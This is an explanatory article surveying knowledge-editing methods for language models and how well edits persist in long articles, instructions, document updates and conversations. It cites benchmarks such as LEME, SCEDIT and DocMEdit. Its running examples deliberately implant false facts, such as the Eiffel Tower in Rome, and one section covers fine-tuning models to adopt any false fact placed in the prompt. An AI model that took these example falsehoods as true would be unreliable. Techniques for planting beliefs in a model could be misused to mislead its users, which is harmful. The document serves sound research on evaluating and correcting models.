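# Persistence of knowledge edits across long documents and multi-turn conversations

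## What a knowledge edit is, and what it means for one to persist

A knowledge edit is a change meant to make a large language model give a new answer for one fact without changing its other answers. Language models learn facts from their training text, and some of those facts are wrong or go out of date. Retraining a model to correct a single fact costs too much, so researchers have developed cheaper methods that target the fact directly. They usually test an edit by asking the model one short question right after making it. But users also ask for articles, paste in long documents before a question, or carry on a conversation for dozens of turns. An edit persists if the model keeps giving the new answer under those conditions.

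Researchers usually write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) write this as (s, r, o, o*) in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* Their example is a correction that changes OpenAI's chief scientist from Ilya Sutskever to Jakub Pachocki. Researchers often install falsehoods instead. For example, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) change the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome in *Long-form evaluation of model editing*. Paris is then the original answer and Rome the new answer.

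A false fact makes for a cleaner experiment, because the model would be very unlikely to say "Rome" without the edit. If the fact is true, the model may already know it. Before editing anything, Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B, a small model from Meta, on the questions from three common editing datasets, and it answered between 37% and 61% of them correctly.

### Four ways to install a fact

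A weight edit changes the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. The best-known method, ROME, comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). To find where a model recalls a fact, Meng and colleagues corrupted its internal representation of the subject, then restored its internal states one at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. Apart from states just before the answer, the strongest effects came from feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, at the last token (word or piece of a word) of the subject's name. ROME treats such a layer as a store that returns a value vector for each key vector. It computes the key for "Eiffel Tower", searches for a value that makes the model continue with "Rome", and writes the pair into the layer's weight matrix with a small algebraic update. The association runs only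 one way, so a model that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome may not name the tower when asked for a landmark there. A successor, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and can install thousands of facts. A later method, AlphaEdit, confines the change to directions in which it should disturb existing knowledge least.

An in-context edit states the new fact in the text that the model reads, without changing the parameters. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) defines it as putting an editing prompt before the question, for example "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. In which city is the Eiffel Tower?" A user who corrects a chatbot during a conversation does much the same thing. This resembles retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and adds them to the prompt. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via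 Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the two by their aim, since retrieval supplements what the parameters hold and an edit has to override it. The parameters themselves still favour Paris, so the edit lasts only as long as the sentence about Rome stays in the text that the model can read.

Memory-based methods keep edits in a separate store. SERAC, which Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) describe in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, stores them in a plain list. When a new input arrives, a small classifier estimates, for each stored edit, the probability that the input falls within that edit's scope, meaning the set of inputs whose correct answer the edit changes. If the highest probability reaches 0.5, a second small network answers, using the input and the best-matching edit. Otherwise the original model answers. GRACE, another memory-based method, keeps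 a codebook of stored values and uses them to adjust what passes between two layers when a query concerns an edited fact. Both methods depend on recognising such queries. If SERAC's classifier misses a question about the tower, the original model answers, most likely with Paris.

The fourth method also changes the parameters, but by ordinary training on a large amount of text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the new fact is true. A language model then writes 40,000 documents that fit this world, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. The researchers mix these with 40,000 ordinary web texts and fine-tune the target model on the mixture. Without the web texts, the trained model brings up the new fact in answer to unrelated questions. They tested the trained models on tasks that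 required using the new fact without being asked for it. For example, after an edit that raised the usual baking temperature of cakes from 350 to 450 °F, the model had to write code for a smart oven. Models trained this way mostly acted on their new facts, except where a fact contradicted basic science or history. Models edited with AlphaEdit did poorly on the same tasks.

Changing facts by training on synthetic documents requires a new training run for each new set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid this by fine-tuning a single model on documents about as many as ten thousand facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a tag. They hoped the model would then treat any fact in the tag as its own knowledge. On simple questions about facts from outside the training set, the share of responses in which the model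 acted on the fact without citing the prompt rose from 0.09 to 0.86. The method combines two kinds of edit, because training makes the model readier to accept a fact, but the fact itself is still in the prompt. It held up less well than training on the single fact when a user pushed back over several turns.

### The four short tests

Researchers judge all of these methods by much the same four scores. Applied to the tower, they look like this:

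| Test | Question after the edit | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | In which city is the Eiffel Tower? | Rome |
| Generalization | Where would a visitor go to see the Eiffel Tower? | Rome |
| Locality | In which city is the Louvre? | Paris, as before |
| Portability | In which country is the Eiffel Tower? | Italy |

Efficacy measures whether the model gives the edited fact when prompted with the wording of the edit itself, and generalization measures whether it still does when the prompt is reworded. Locality measures whether the edit damages facts it should not touch. CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' dataset of 21,919 false facts, tests locality with other subjects that share the original object, such as the Louvre. Huang and colleagues instead test it with a different question about the same subject, such as who runs OpenAI after an edit to its chief scientist. Portability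 measures whether the model also gets the consequences of the edit right. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) gives a typical example, a question about which country has the world's tallest building. To answer it, the model has to chain one triple (the tallest building is the Burj Khalifa) to a second (the Burj Khalifa is in the United Arab Emirates).

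Datasets differ in what they count as a successful edit. In CounterFact, an edit from "Paris" to "Rome" succeeds if the model gives "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris" as the next word. In zsRE, an older question-answering dataset, the new answer must be the model's top prediction. By the CounterFact measure, ROME raised efficacy on GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, from 22.2% to 100%, and the score on reworded prompts from 24.7% to 96.4%. The locality score fell slightly, from 78.1% to 75.4%.

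These figures describe very little of a model's behaviour because, as Rosati and colleagues point out, all four tests measure only the next few tokens after a short prompt. The CounterFact comparison doesn't require the model to write anything. A model passes if it gives "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris", even if its most likely next word is "Milan". Such tests are convenient because the answer has one known position, so a program can score thousands of edits without a judge. In a page of prose, the tower's location may appear anywhere, in any wording, several times or not at all. Meng and colleagues also generated longer passages and compared their vocabulary with that of reference texts, but Rosati and colleagues found that automatic measures of this sort generally agree poorly with human ratings.

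Even when all the questions are short, an edit's efficacy on one test predicts little about how it does on others. When Huang and colleagues tested only facts the model got wrong before the edit, one fine-tuning method that scores near 100% on the older datasets fell to around 60% on two of their three models. GRACE had the best efficacy of the seven methods they compared, yet it did worse than the unedited model on differently framed questions about the same facts. Since rewording a question can make an edit fail, edits should be tested separately over several thousand words of text.

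### Four kinds of distance

One kind of distance is the amount of text the model has already written. Suppose a user asks the edited model for a long article on the Eiffel Tower. The opening sentence may put the tower in Rome, but the fifth paragraph may have visitors looking down on the Seine in Paris, even though the user has not asked a second question.

Text can also come before the question, as when a user pastes in ten pages and then asks where the tower stands. Researchers often use filler, which is text unrelated to the edited fact that serves only to add length. Related text also supplies hints. A page about the tower's engineer or its neighbouring park points to Paris even if the word "Paris" never occurs. In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) note that standard prompts are short compared with what current models can accept, and they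 put both related and unrelated passages before the question.

In a conversation, an edit must also persist across turns. The user might ask about the tower in the first message and return to it in the twentieth. The user might also doubt the model's answer or argue with it. Such challenges are a separate pressure from distance, so a test that combines the two cannot show how much of any failure is due to the number of turns alone.

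The last kind of distance is the gap between a stated correction and its use. For example, a user tells the model that the tower now stands in Rome, talks about other things for forty messages, and then asks for a sightseeing plan. This distance exists only for in-context edits, because only they have a position in the text. A weight edit changes a matrix that the model uses to process every token, early or late. If a weight edit fails late in the text, the intervening text has probably changed the internal states that the edit was built to act on. The failure cannot come from losing track of a stated correction, because a weight edit doesn't rely on one.

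In practice, the four distances vary together. By the twentieth turn of a conversation, thousands of tokens may precede the question, and the model wrote many of them. An experiment that varies the number of turns therefore also varies the length of the input and the amount of text written by the model, unless its designers hold those fixed.

### Measuring persistence

To say how well edits persist, a researcher needs to follow the same edits from a short prompt to a longer one. Let S₀ be the set of edits that succeed in a short prompt, and S_d the set that succeed at distance d, where d might be 5,000 tokens of filler or twenty turns. The retention rate is the share of the first set that also belongs to the second:

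$$R(d) = \frac{|S_0 \cap S_d|}{|S_0|}$$

In a hypothetical test, a researcher installs 100 edits, and 90 succeed in a short prompt. She then repeats each question after 5,000 tokens of filler. Of the 90, 54 still produce the new answer, 27 produce the original answer, and 9 produce something else. The retention rate is 54/90, or 60%. Dividing by 100 would give 54%, but that would count the ten edits that never worked as failures caused by the filler.

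The 27 cases are reversions, in which the model again puts the tower in Paris. In the other 9 losses, it gives a third answer, such as Madrid. Reversion suggests that the old association is still in the model and has overridden the new one, whereas a third answer suggests that the edit disturbed the old association without securely replacing it. Comparing only the probabilities of the old and new answers cannot reveal a third answer, so someone has to read what the model writes. Ma and colleagues do this for their dialogues, and they count returns to the original answer separately from cases in which the model drops the new answer and settles on neither.

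A retention rate should be reported with the initial success rate. If only 10 of a method's 100 edits succeed and 9 of those last, its retention rate is 90%, but the method is still of little use. *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) defines retention differently, as the share of all tested edits that give the new answer. The two definitions are equivalent in that study because Wen and Zhang kept optimising each edit until it succeeded.

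### Losses that come from changing the weights

However, Wen and Zhang trained the model further between their first and second tests, so they were studying something other than distance. Two kinds of loss arise this way, and both can be mistaken for a lack of persistence.

One threat to an edit's persistence comes from later edits, which may overwrite it. *ForgetBench* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) installed up to 500 facts one after another and repeatedly retested the earlier ones. It defines an edit's age as the number of edits made since, and the half-life as the age at which accuracy has dropped to half its starting level. For AlphaEdit on Llama-3.1 8B, a small Meta model, the half-life was 236 edits when each edit concerned an isolated fact, such as a person's age.

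The other comes from later fine-tuning for some unrelated purpose. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) covered 254 combinations of model, editing method and fine-tuning, and found that edits generally decay. In the case it reports as the worst, 10,000 AlphaEdit edits on the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, 25.27% of the successful edits failed after fine-tuning. That is hard to reconcile with the average efficacy for the same run, which fell from 89.81% to 49.97%. If both numbers used the same pass-or-fail criterion, at least 44% of the successful edits must have been lost, so the 25.27% figure should be treated with some caution. Erased edits did not always revert to the original fact. One edit had changed an engraver's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered London.

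Asking the short question again in a fresh conversation distinguishes these losses from a failure over distance. Overwriting and fine-tuning change the parameters, so the new answer may be permanently lost. When an edit fails only because of what the model has read or written since the start of the prompt, the parameters are unchanged. An edited model that places the tower in Paris at the end of a long document should therefore place it in Rome again in a fresh conversation.

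## Articles and other long texts written by edited models

The main early test of whether an edit holds in a whole article is LEME (long-form evaluation of model editing), which Rosati and colleagues published in 2024. They edited GPT-2 XL (released in 2019), GPT-J (2021) and two versions of Llama 2 (2023), as well as GPT-4, which they could edit only through the prompt. These models are far weaker than current ones, so LEME's scores now matter less than its design and the kinds of failure it revealed. Later work still uses the test, often with the same old models. For instance, *AlphaEdit* (2024) reports strong LEME results for its method on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL.

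### Two articles for every edit

For each edit, the model writes two articles. In the Eiffel Tower example, one prompt requests an article on the tower that covers its city, country, location and architect. The other requests an article on the Champ de Mars, the park beside the tower, that covers its city, country, nearby landmarks and restaurants. The prompts name these properties but don't give their values, so the model has to supply them. If the prompt only requested "an article about the Eiffel Tower", the model might never mention a city.

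Rosati and colleagues chose the second entity by searching Wikidata, a public database of facts, for the item that shares the most properties with the edited subject and links to the original object. This gave them 3,867 pairs of prompts from CounterFact and 3,522 from zsRE. The model writes each article without seeing the other, so it cannot refer to one to keep the other consistent.

Raters then score the pair from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) on nine statements, which cover five qualities:

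- Edit consistency: the article on the subject treats the new fact as true, and the related article does not contradict it.
- Factual consistency: apart from the new fact, most of the old facts are still true in each article.
- Internal consistency: neither article contradicts itself, and the two do not contradict each other.
- Topicality: each article stays on its subject.
- Naturalness: a person might have written the text.

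Eight computer science students gave 648 ratings to 72 articles written for 12 CounterFact edits. The articles came from Llama-2-7b-chat without an edit, from the same model after a ROME edit, and from Rosati and colleagues, who wrote as if the edit were true. The unedited model's articles provide a lower bound for edit consistency. The human-written articles show that a writer can adopt the new fact without changing most other facts, and they received the highest ratings on every quality. ROME's articles scored below the unedited model's on nearly everything except edit consistency and topicality.

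The students did not agree well. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they do no better than chance, was about 0.3 at first. After Rosati and colleagues replaced the least reliable raters, it rose only to 0.348. Agreement was 0.55 on edit consistency, 0.21 on factual consistency and −0.02 on internal consistency, so the edit consistency scores deserve some trust and the internal consistency scores very little.

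To rate more articles, Rosati and colleagues trained a smaller language model, DeBERTaV3, on 7,164 ratings by GPT-4 together with the students' ratings. They also trained a classifier on roughly 1,500 human labels to judge whether an article supports, contradicts or is neutral toward a single claim, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". It matched human labels 85% of the time. Counting contradictions this way is a useful check on the ratings because it doesn't rely on anyone's overall impression of a text.

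### What the articles scored

The main experiment covered 300 edits. A hundred came from CounterFact, a hundred replaced a true zsRE answer with a false one, and a hundred replaced a false zsRE answer with the true one. The methods included MEND, which trains a small extra network to compute changes to the weights, and IKE, a form of in-context editing that adds worked examples to the prompt. These are the automatic ratings for Llama-2-7b-chat:

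| Method | Edit consistency, article on the subject | Edit consistency, related article | Factual consistency, article on the subject | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| In-context edit (IKE) | 4.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 5.1 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| MEND | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| ROME | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 6.2 |
| MEMIT | 5.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 6.2 |

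An average of 5.4 might suggest that the typical article mostly followed the edit, with a few lapses. The spread of the ratings points to something else. On a scale from 1 to 7, the largest standard deviation possible with a mean of 5.4 is

$$\sqrt{(7-5.4)(5.4-1)} \approx 2.65$$

and ratings reach it only if every one of them is a 1 or a 7. The standard deviations were 2.6 for ROME and 2.7 for MEMIT. So nearly all the articles must have scored at one end or the other, with roughly three in four treating the new fact as true and one in four not doing so. The same arithmetic gives about six in ten for in-context editing and two in ten for the unedited model. (The unedited model can agree with an "edit" because some zsRE edits installed facts it already held.)

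The edit carried over poorly to the related article, which scored 3.5 after a ROME edit and 2.0 without any edit. A model that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome will therefore often go on to describe a park in Paris with the tower beside it.

ROME and MEMIT also lowered factual consistency, from 3.5 to 1.9 and 2.0. This is factual drift, in which an edit causes unwanted changes to other facts stated in a long text. Articles from models edited with either method also contradicted a larger share of known facts than the unedited model's articles did, according to the classifier. Rosati and colleagues found no significant correlation between edit consistency and factual consistency, so drift was not simply a side effect of successful edits.

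### Short tests as a guide to articles

Rosati and colleagues also ran the usual short tests and compared the scores with those from the long texts. Edit consistency correlated only weakly with success on the short edit prompt (0.10), generalization (0.13), locality (0.17) and portability (0.17). Factual and internal consistency had almost no correlation with any short score (−0.08 to 0.05).

The result for internal consistency proves little, since the human raters could not agree on that quality and nearly all the scores were above 6. Edit consistency is another matter. The raters understood it, and the automatic rater agreed well with them (alpha of 0.78). A selection of the CounterFact results shows how far the two kinds of test can diverge:

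| Model and method | Success on the short prompt | Edit consistency, article on the subject | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | n/a | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| GPT-J, in-context edit | 92% | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| GPT-J, MEND | 91% | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 84% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, unedited | n/a | 1.2 | 6.9 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, in-context edit | 22% | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, fine-tuning | 31% | 5.9 | 3.6 |
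| Llama-2-7b-chat, ROME | 97% | 5.6 | 6.1 |

On GPT-J, in-context editing and MEND both passed more than 90% of the short tests, yet the articles written by the edited models scored barely higher than those of an unedited model. This is LEME's clearest evidence that an edit can work in a short prompt and then be missing from a longer text. It doesn't give a retention rate, because nobody has reported how many of the edits that passed the short test also held in the article. A low score could also mean either that the article returned to the original answer or that it left the subject out.

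In-context editing on Llama-2-7b-chat had a similar article score, 2.5, but it had already failed 78% of the short tests. Most of those edits never took hold, so their absence from the articles is not a loss of persistence. Fine-tuning passed only 31% of the short tests but then got the best edit consistency of any method, partly because the fine-tuned model tended to insert the new object everywhere. After one such edit, an article on the British politician Tony Benn gave his birthplace as Boston, named his parents as "Boston and Boston", and described his career as a series of Boston elections.

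A high score on the standard tests is therefore weak evidence that an editing method will produce good articles. One reason is that if a method passes 97% of its short tests, those tests hardly distinguish between its edits, so they cannot predict which articles will fail. Rosati and colleagues suspect a deeper cause, that the short tests mostly measure which words tend to occur together.

In-context editing also depended heavily on what the new fact was. On Llama-2-7b-chat it scored 2.5 on CounterFact, whose facts are false and deliberately unlikely, 5.4 on false zsRE facts and 6.5 on true ones. ROME stayed between 5.3 and 5.6 on all three. The average of 4.7 for in-context editing therefore understates how well it did with real corrections, although Llama already held many of the true zsRE facts before the edit. (Comparisons with the unedited model are safest on CounterFact, because Rosati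 and colleagues list identical unedited scores for the true and the false zsRE edits, which is unlikely to be right.)

### How the articles go wrong

Rosati and colleagues read 200 of the lowest-rated CounterFact articles, 20 for each method on each of two models. Because they chose the worst cases, the examples show what kinds of failure exist but not how common they are.

The clearest failure is when the model reverts to the original fact partway through a text. After a MEMIT edit, Llama-2-7b-chat attributed the iPod to Nintendo, then in the next sentence called it a media player developed by Apple. The edit would have passed a short test that ended at "Nintendo".

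Other articles keep the new answer but switch to a different subject. One MEMIT edit changed Milan's country to Japan. The resulting article opens by calling Milan Japan's capital and largest city, which goes beyond the edit, and then describes Tokyo's legislature and governor. A reader who checks only the country will find no mistake, because the whole article is about a place in Japan. This error is neither a reversion nor a third answer.

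Text from GPT-J drifted off its subject in the same way, but more slowly. An article about the Marathon Oil Tower first places it in Boston, then gives "the Empire Building" as another name for it, and from then on describes the Empire Building, including a large white cat on the second floor that brings good luck. In a third article, the actor Alain Delon's name becomes "Deloy" and later "Deloyg".

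After some edits, the model describes a different person with the same name. MEMIT changed the birthplace of the French writer Paul Guimard to Russia, and the model then wrote about a French cosplayer named Paul Guimard, born in Russia in 1985. Its article on the writer Benoîte Groult mentions the original Guimard, her friend and fellow writer, with no sign of the change. So the edit seems to have left the model's knowledge of Guimard intact and led it to invent someone else who fits the new fact. Asking only "Where was Paul Guimard born?" would not reveal this.

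In-context edits also fail, though the text is usually more fluent. Llama-2-7b-chat followed an edit placing the Dawa River in Malta and wrote that it flows through Valletta to the Mediterranean, but then called it a tributary of the Jubba, which it placed in Somalia. GPT-4 was prompted with a false statement about where a Florida river ends. It called the statement wrong in its article on the river but presented it as a recent clarification in the related article. The statement was in the prompt both times, so the inconsistency arose because GPT-4 evaluated the claim differently, not because the edit was lost.

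LEME provides less evidence about reversion than its size suggests. A model can only revert to an answer it once gave, and Llama-2-7b-chat knew the original fact in only 18% of the CounterFact cases, and GPT-J in 8%. Most of these edits therefore taught the model something new about a subject it knew little about. Where the model did know the original fact, edit consistency was slightly lower, as one would expect if the old association competes with the new one.

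### When a changed fact is an error

LEME counts some consequences of an edit as drift. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, an article should place it in Italy, yet the raters' instructions give the change from France to Italy as an example of poor factual consistency. In another example, an article that moves the Champ de Mars park to Rome along with the tower gets top marks for edit consistency, but elsewhere in the instructions an article that makes the same move gets the lowest marks for factual consistency. A model that infers that the park must move too is therefore rewarded on one score and penalized on the other.

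Consequences of this sort probably explain only part of the drift. On the false zsRE facts, in-context editing and ROME had almost the same edit consistency on Llama-2-7b-chat, both in the article on the subject (5.4 and 5.3) and in the related article (3.6 and 3.4). Both methods made the same edits, so the consequences were the same too. But factual consistency in the article on the subject was 2.9 for in-context editing and 1.9 for ROME. ROME's lower score most likely comes from damage to facts unrelated to the edit.

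Individual articles support this. A birthplace in Russia gives no reason to change Guimard's birth year or profession. When MEMIT moved the actress Jeanne Moreau's birthplace to Poland, her teacher Denis d'Inès also became Polish in the related article. A fine-tuning edit that moved the band Barren Earth to Sydney also gave it new members and a different musical style.

Other cases are less clear. One edit changed the birthplace of the philosopher Martin Buber to Bangalore, and in the resulting article he speaks Kannada at home, learns Sanskrit at school and takes his doctorate at Bangalore University. Almost none of this matches his life, but a Buber born in Bangalore might well have lived that way, and Rosati and colleagues list the article among the good edits. They accept that drift can be desirable when an edit implies other changes, as long as the text doesn't contradict itself. It's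 hard to require more than consistency when the edited fact is invented, because no real-world fact determines what else would have been different. This is mostly not a problem when an edit corrects an error, since a researcher can check the rest of the article against reality.

LEME provides little evidence about how far an edit's effects spread, because each test includes only one related entity, the one most closely tied to the subject. Its articles are also no longer than about a paragraph, and each is rated as a whole, so the ratings don't show whether failures become more frequent towards the end.

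### Step-by-step instructions

Later research has used "long-form editing" for several different tasks. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026), for instance, the task is a passage edit. The edit is a long statement about a writer and her best-known novel, and the model must continue a biography with that statement. Two tests from 2025 are closer to LEME, which tests whether the model uses an edited fact in a larger piece of writing.

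In *SCEDIT*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ask edited models for instructions instead of an article. After the edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, they ask how someone from China can travel to the tower, without naming Paris or Rome. The model has to answer in at most nine steps of fewer than eight words each, so the whole answer is at most 63 words, shorter than most LEME articles. The new fact still has to shape what the user does, because instructions that begin with a flight to Paris are useless if the tower is in Rome.

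One part of the benchmark uses 1,830 false facts from CounterFact, and the other uses 1,762 real changes that Wikipedia editors made between January 2021 and February 2023. Each edit has about four questions. Li and colleagues restored the original model after every edit so that edits could not interfere with one another.

They scored the results in two ways. For the token score, GPT-4o wrote instructions based on the original fact, and Li and colleagues cut them off just before the original answer, as in "Step 4: Buy a flight ticket to". As in CounterFact, the edited model passes if it gives "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris". This resembles teacher forcing, in which a model is scored on correct earlier words instead of its own, because GPT-4o wrote all the earlier steps. It tests whether the edit works in the middle of a plan, but not whether the model would have reached that step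 by itself. For the text score, the edited model writes all the steps and GPT-4o rates them from 1 to 7. The rating that Li and colleagues call coherence measures agreement with the new fact, much like LEME's edit consistency.

These are the CounterFact results for Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model from Meta:

| Method | New answer preferred, short prompt | New answer preferred, mid-instructions | Original answer kept for neighbouring facts | Agreement of the model's own instructions with the new fact (1–7) |
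|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.3% | 9.2% | 92.5% | 2.48 |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 98.8% | 8.4% | 2.97 |
| ROME | 99.95% | 90.2% | 75.7% | 4.32 |
| MEMIT | 98.6% | 58.9% | 92.1% | 3.67 |
| In-context edit | 92.3% | 77.0% | 56.5% | 4.35 |

ROME and MEMIT score nearly the same on the short prompt, but they differ by more than 30 points in the middle of a set of instructions. The older models show even sharper drops. MEND on GPT-J fell from 97.3% to 23.4%, while the unedited model scored 16.1%. Averaged over all methods, the mid-instruction score was 27% lower than the usual score on reworded prompts, so the loss is larger than the one caused by a change of wording. But a list of steps is a different kind of text as well as a longer one, so the extra loss may not come from length.

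Scores fall further once the model writes the whole text, most of all with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning passed 98.8% of the mid-instruction tests, but it did so by making the model produce the new answer almost regardless of the question. When Li and colleagues changed the native language of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes from Dutch to English, the fine-tuned model wrote "English" over and over. The ROME-edited model wrote instructions built around Arabic, yet its token scores for that edit were all good because they compare only English with Dutch. With the in-context edit, the model treated the request as a translation task. Only the MEMIT-edited model wrote usable instructions about English.

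Across all the edits, the mid-instruction score had a correlation of only 0.17 with the agreement of the full text, about the same as the highest correlations in LEME. However, the text ratings penalize instructions that mention neither answer. These get 3, while instructions that mix both answers get 2 and those that mention only the original answer get 1. A model that writes "book a flight to the nearest airport" therefore scores far below 7 even though it hasn't reverted to the original answer. ROME's average of 4.32 could reflect many such omissions, but Li and colleagues don't report how many there were. Human raters also agreed only moderately on this score, with an alpha of 0.35.

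Li and colleagues also ran the in-context part of the test on larger commercial models, with 100 edits each. Stating the new fact in one sentence before the question raised GPT-4o's agreement from 2.82 to 4.55, DeepSeek-V3's from 2.96 to 4.84 and Claude 3.5's from 2.22 to 3.65. Adding worked examples of instructions that follow from an edited fact raised the scores to 5.44, 5.69 and 6.06. The models had little chance to lose track of the new fact, because it was close to the question and the answer was short. The improvement therefore suggests that they had been unsure whether to act on a false statement. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that Claude's starting score was low because its safety training leads it to reject misinformation.

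As in LEME, the better method depends on whether the fact is true. With GPT-J, ROME beat the in-context edit on false facts in the mid-instruction test (86.5% against 71.0%), but the in-context edit did better on real Wikipedia changes (85.1% against 74.3%). A larger model may adopt falsehoods more readily, as long as they aren't absurd. Besides training models on documents, Slocum and colleagues tested 24 false facts, each with a system prompt telling Llama 3.3 70B to believe it. On practical tasks like the smart oven one, the model consistently used all but the most blatant falsehoods.

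### Updating a document

The other 2025 test gives the model a text to revise. *DocMEdit* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pairs the introductions of Wikipedia articles from 1 November 2023 with their versions from a year later, keeping only pairs in which the later version contains at least one new entity. The model receives the old introduction and has to rewrite it to include the new facts, leaving everything else unchanged. The dataset contains 37,990 introductions, with an average of 2.78 new facts each.

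The "document-level" target texts are short for documents. They average 868 units, which are almost certainly characters, because the same count gives 6.65 for CounterFact, where the answer is usually a single word. 868 characters is around 140 words.

The methods also give the model very different tasks. With fine-tuning and MEMIT, the facts are in the weights, and the prompt contains one worked example, the old introduction and the words "Updated version:". The prompt doesn't include what has changed or mark which statement is out of date, so the model has to recall the right facts on its own and decide where they belong. IKE and two other retrieval methods, SKEME and EREN, put up to five retrieved facts in the prompt, so the model only has to copy them into the right place. Any performance gap between the two groups is therefore partly due to the difference between recalling facts and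 reading them.

Zeng and colleagues measured success by the entities in the output. For each new fact, their most informative score measures what share of the entities the fact should have added appear in the text. On Llama 2, the unedited model scored 0.5%, MEMIT 2.5%, fine-tuning 7.2%, IKE 12.2% and SKEME 23.9%. Retrieval brought the much larger DeepSeek-V3 to between 45% and 56%, but that model scored 27% without being given any new facts, perhaps because some of them were in its training data.

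In one example from Llama 2, the new fact was that the Andersons Cove rock formation lies on top of the Belle Bay Formation in Newfoundland. Both retrieval methods added exactly that. The fine-tuned model instead added that Belle Bay is over 800 million years old, and the MEMIT-edited model changed the name to "the Bay Formation" and rewrote the description. Neither mentioned Andersons Cove. Zeng and colleagues classified the errors in a hundred outputs for each combination of model and method. Of these errors, 78.4% were unsupported additions like the one about the formation's age, and only 8.6% were cases where the model ignored a fact it should have used.

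Much of the damage to unrelated content occurs even without editing. The unedited Llama 2 kept only 55% of the entities that should have stayed in the text, because it was bad at copying an introduction. MEMIT reduced this to 35% and fine-tuning to 39%, so editing did have a side effect, but IKE, which doesn't change the weights, also reduced it to 36%. DeepSeek-V3 kept about 89% or more with every method.

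A perfect score is also sometimes impossible. In one example from the dataset, the new introduction places an Azerbaijani village in Khojaly District. The model is told that the village belonged to Shusha District until December 2023, but not which district it joined afterwards. Zeng and colleagues deliberately included updates that require knowledge beyond the supplied facts, so some of the low scores reflect missing information.

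Zeng and colleagues also examined how results on Llama 2 changed with length. When the old and new introductions together totalled at most 512 units, retrieval scored higher than the unedited model, while fine-tuning and MEMIT scored lower. Between 512 and 1,024 units only retrieval helped, and beyond that almost every method failed. Scores also fell as the number of new facts rose, and with five or more facts fine-tuning scored higher than retrieval. This may be because each prompt included at most five retrieved facts, which only partly covers a document with more. Longer introductions probably also contain more new facts, and the study did not vary length while holding the number of facts fixed. The unedited model's scores also fell on longer introductions, so at least part of the decline would occur without any edit.

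## Why an edit can hold in the first words and fail later in the same answer

The articles collected for LEME include several in which a model states the new fact and contradicts it a sentence later. This can happen because a language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer y, made of n tokens, to a prompt x is therefore a product:

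$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

A weight edit is usually designed to raise the probability of the new answer right after a short prompt. Each later prediction also depends on what the model has just written, which can support the edit or work against it.

Rozner, Battash and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization*, illustrate this with an edit that changes Lionel Messi's birthplace to "Milan, Italy". Given the prompt "Lionel Messi was born in the city of", an unedited model continues with "Rosario", and both the prompt and "Rosario" then favour "Argentina". If the text says "Milan" instead, the model's knowledge of Messi still favours "Argentina", but "Milan" favours "Italy". An edited model that has written "Milan" may therefore continue with "Italy" even if the edit did not change its knowledge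 of Messi's country.

The same influence can work against the edit. Suppose the edited model opens its answer with Messi's childhood at Newell's Old Boys, a football club in Rosario. The club's name makes "Rosario" and "Argentina" more likely again before the answer gives his birthplace. So whether an edit holds can depend on which facts the answer mentions first.

Rozner and colleagues use the example to explain a training method and don't measure how strong either influence is. Their method raises the probability of the new answer and lowers that of the original. Making "Argentina" less likely after "Rosario" might damage the model's knowledge of where Rosario is, so they always put the earlier words of the new answer before the word they are training on.

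Even correct earlier words can weaken an edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. The edit, a version of MEMIT, was optimised only for a fully blank answer. The researchers then revealed the correct answer one token at a time, so that the model's own mistakes could not explain a failure. Some edits that had predicted every token correctly from the blank state lost part of the answer as tokens were revealed. Most language models write from left to right, so the result may not carry over exactly, but it suggests that a change in context can make an edit fail later in an answer, even without an earlier error.

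### What the usual scoring misses

Most tests of edits would not detect these failures, partly because teacher forcing is common. In a teacher-forced test, a program feeds the model the expected answer token by token and checks each prediction, even if the model would have written something different. The technique began as a way of training models, and *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) traces it to work by Williams and Zipser in 1989.

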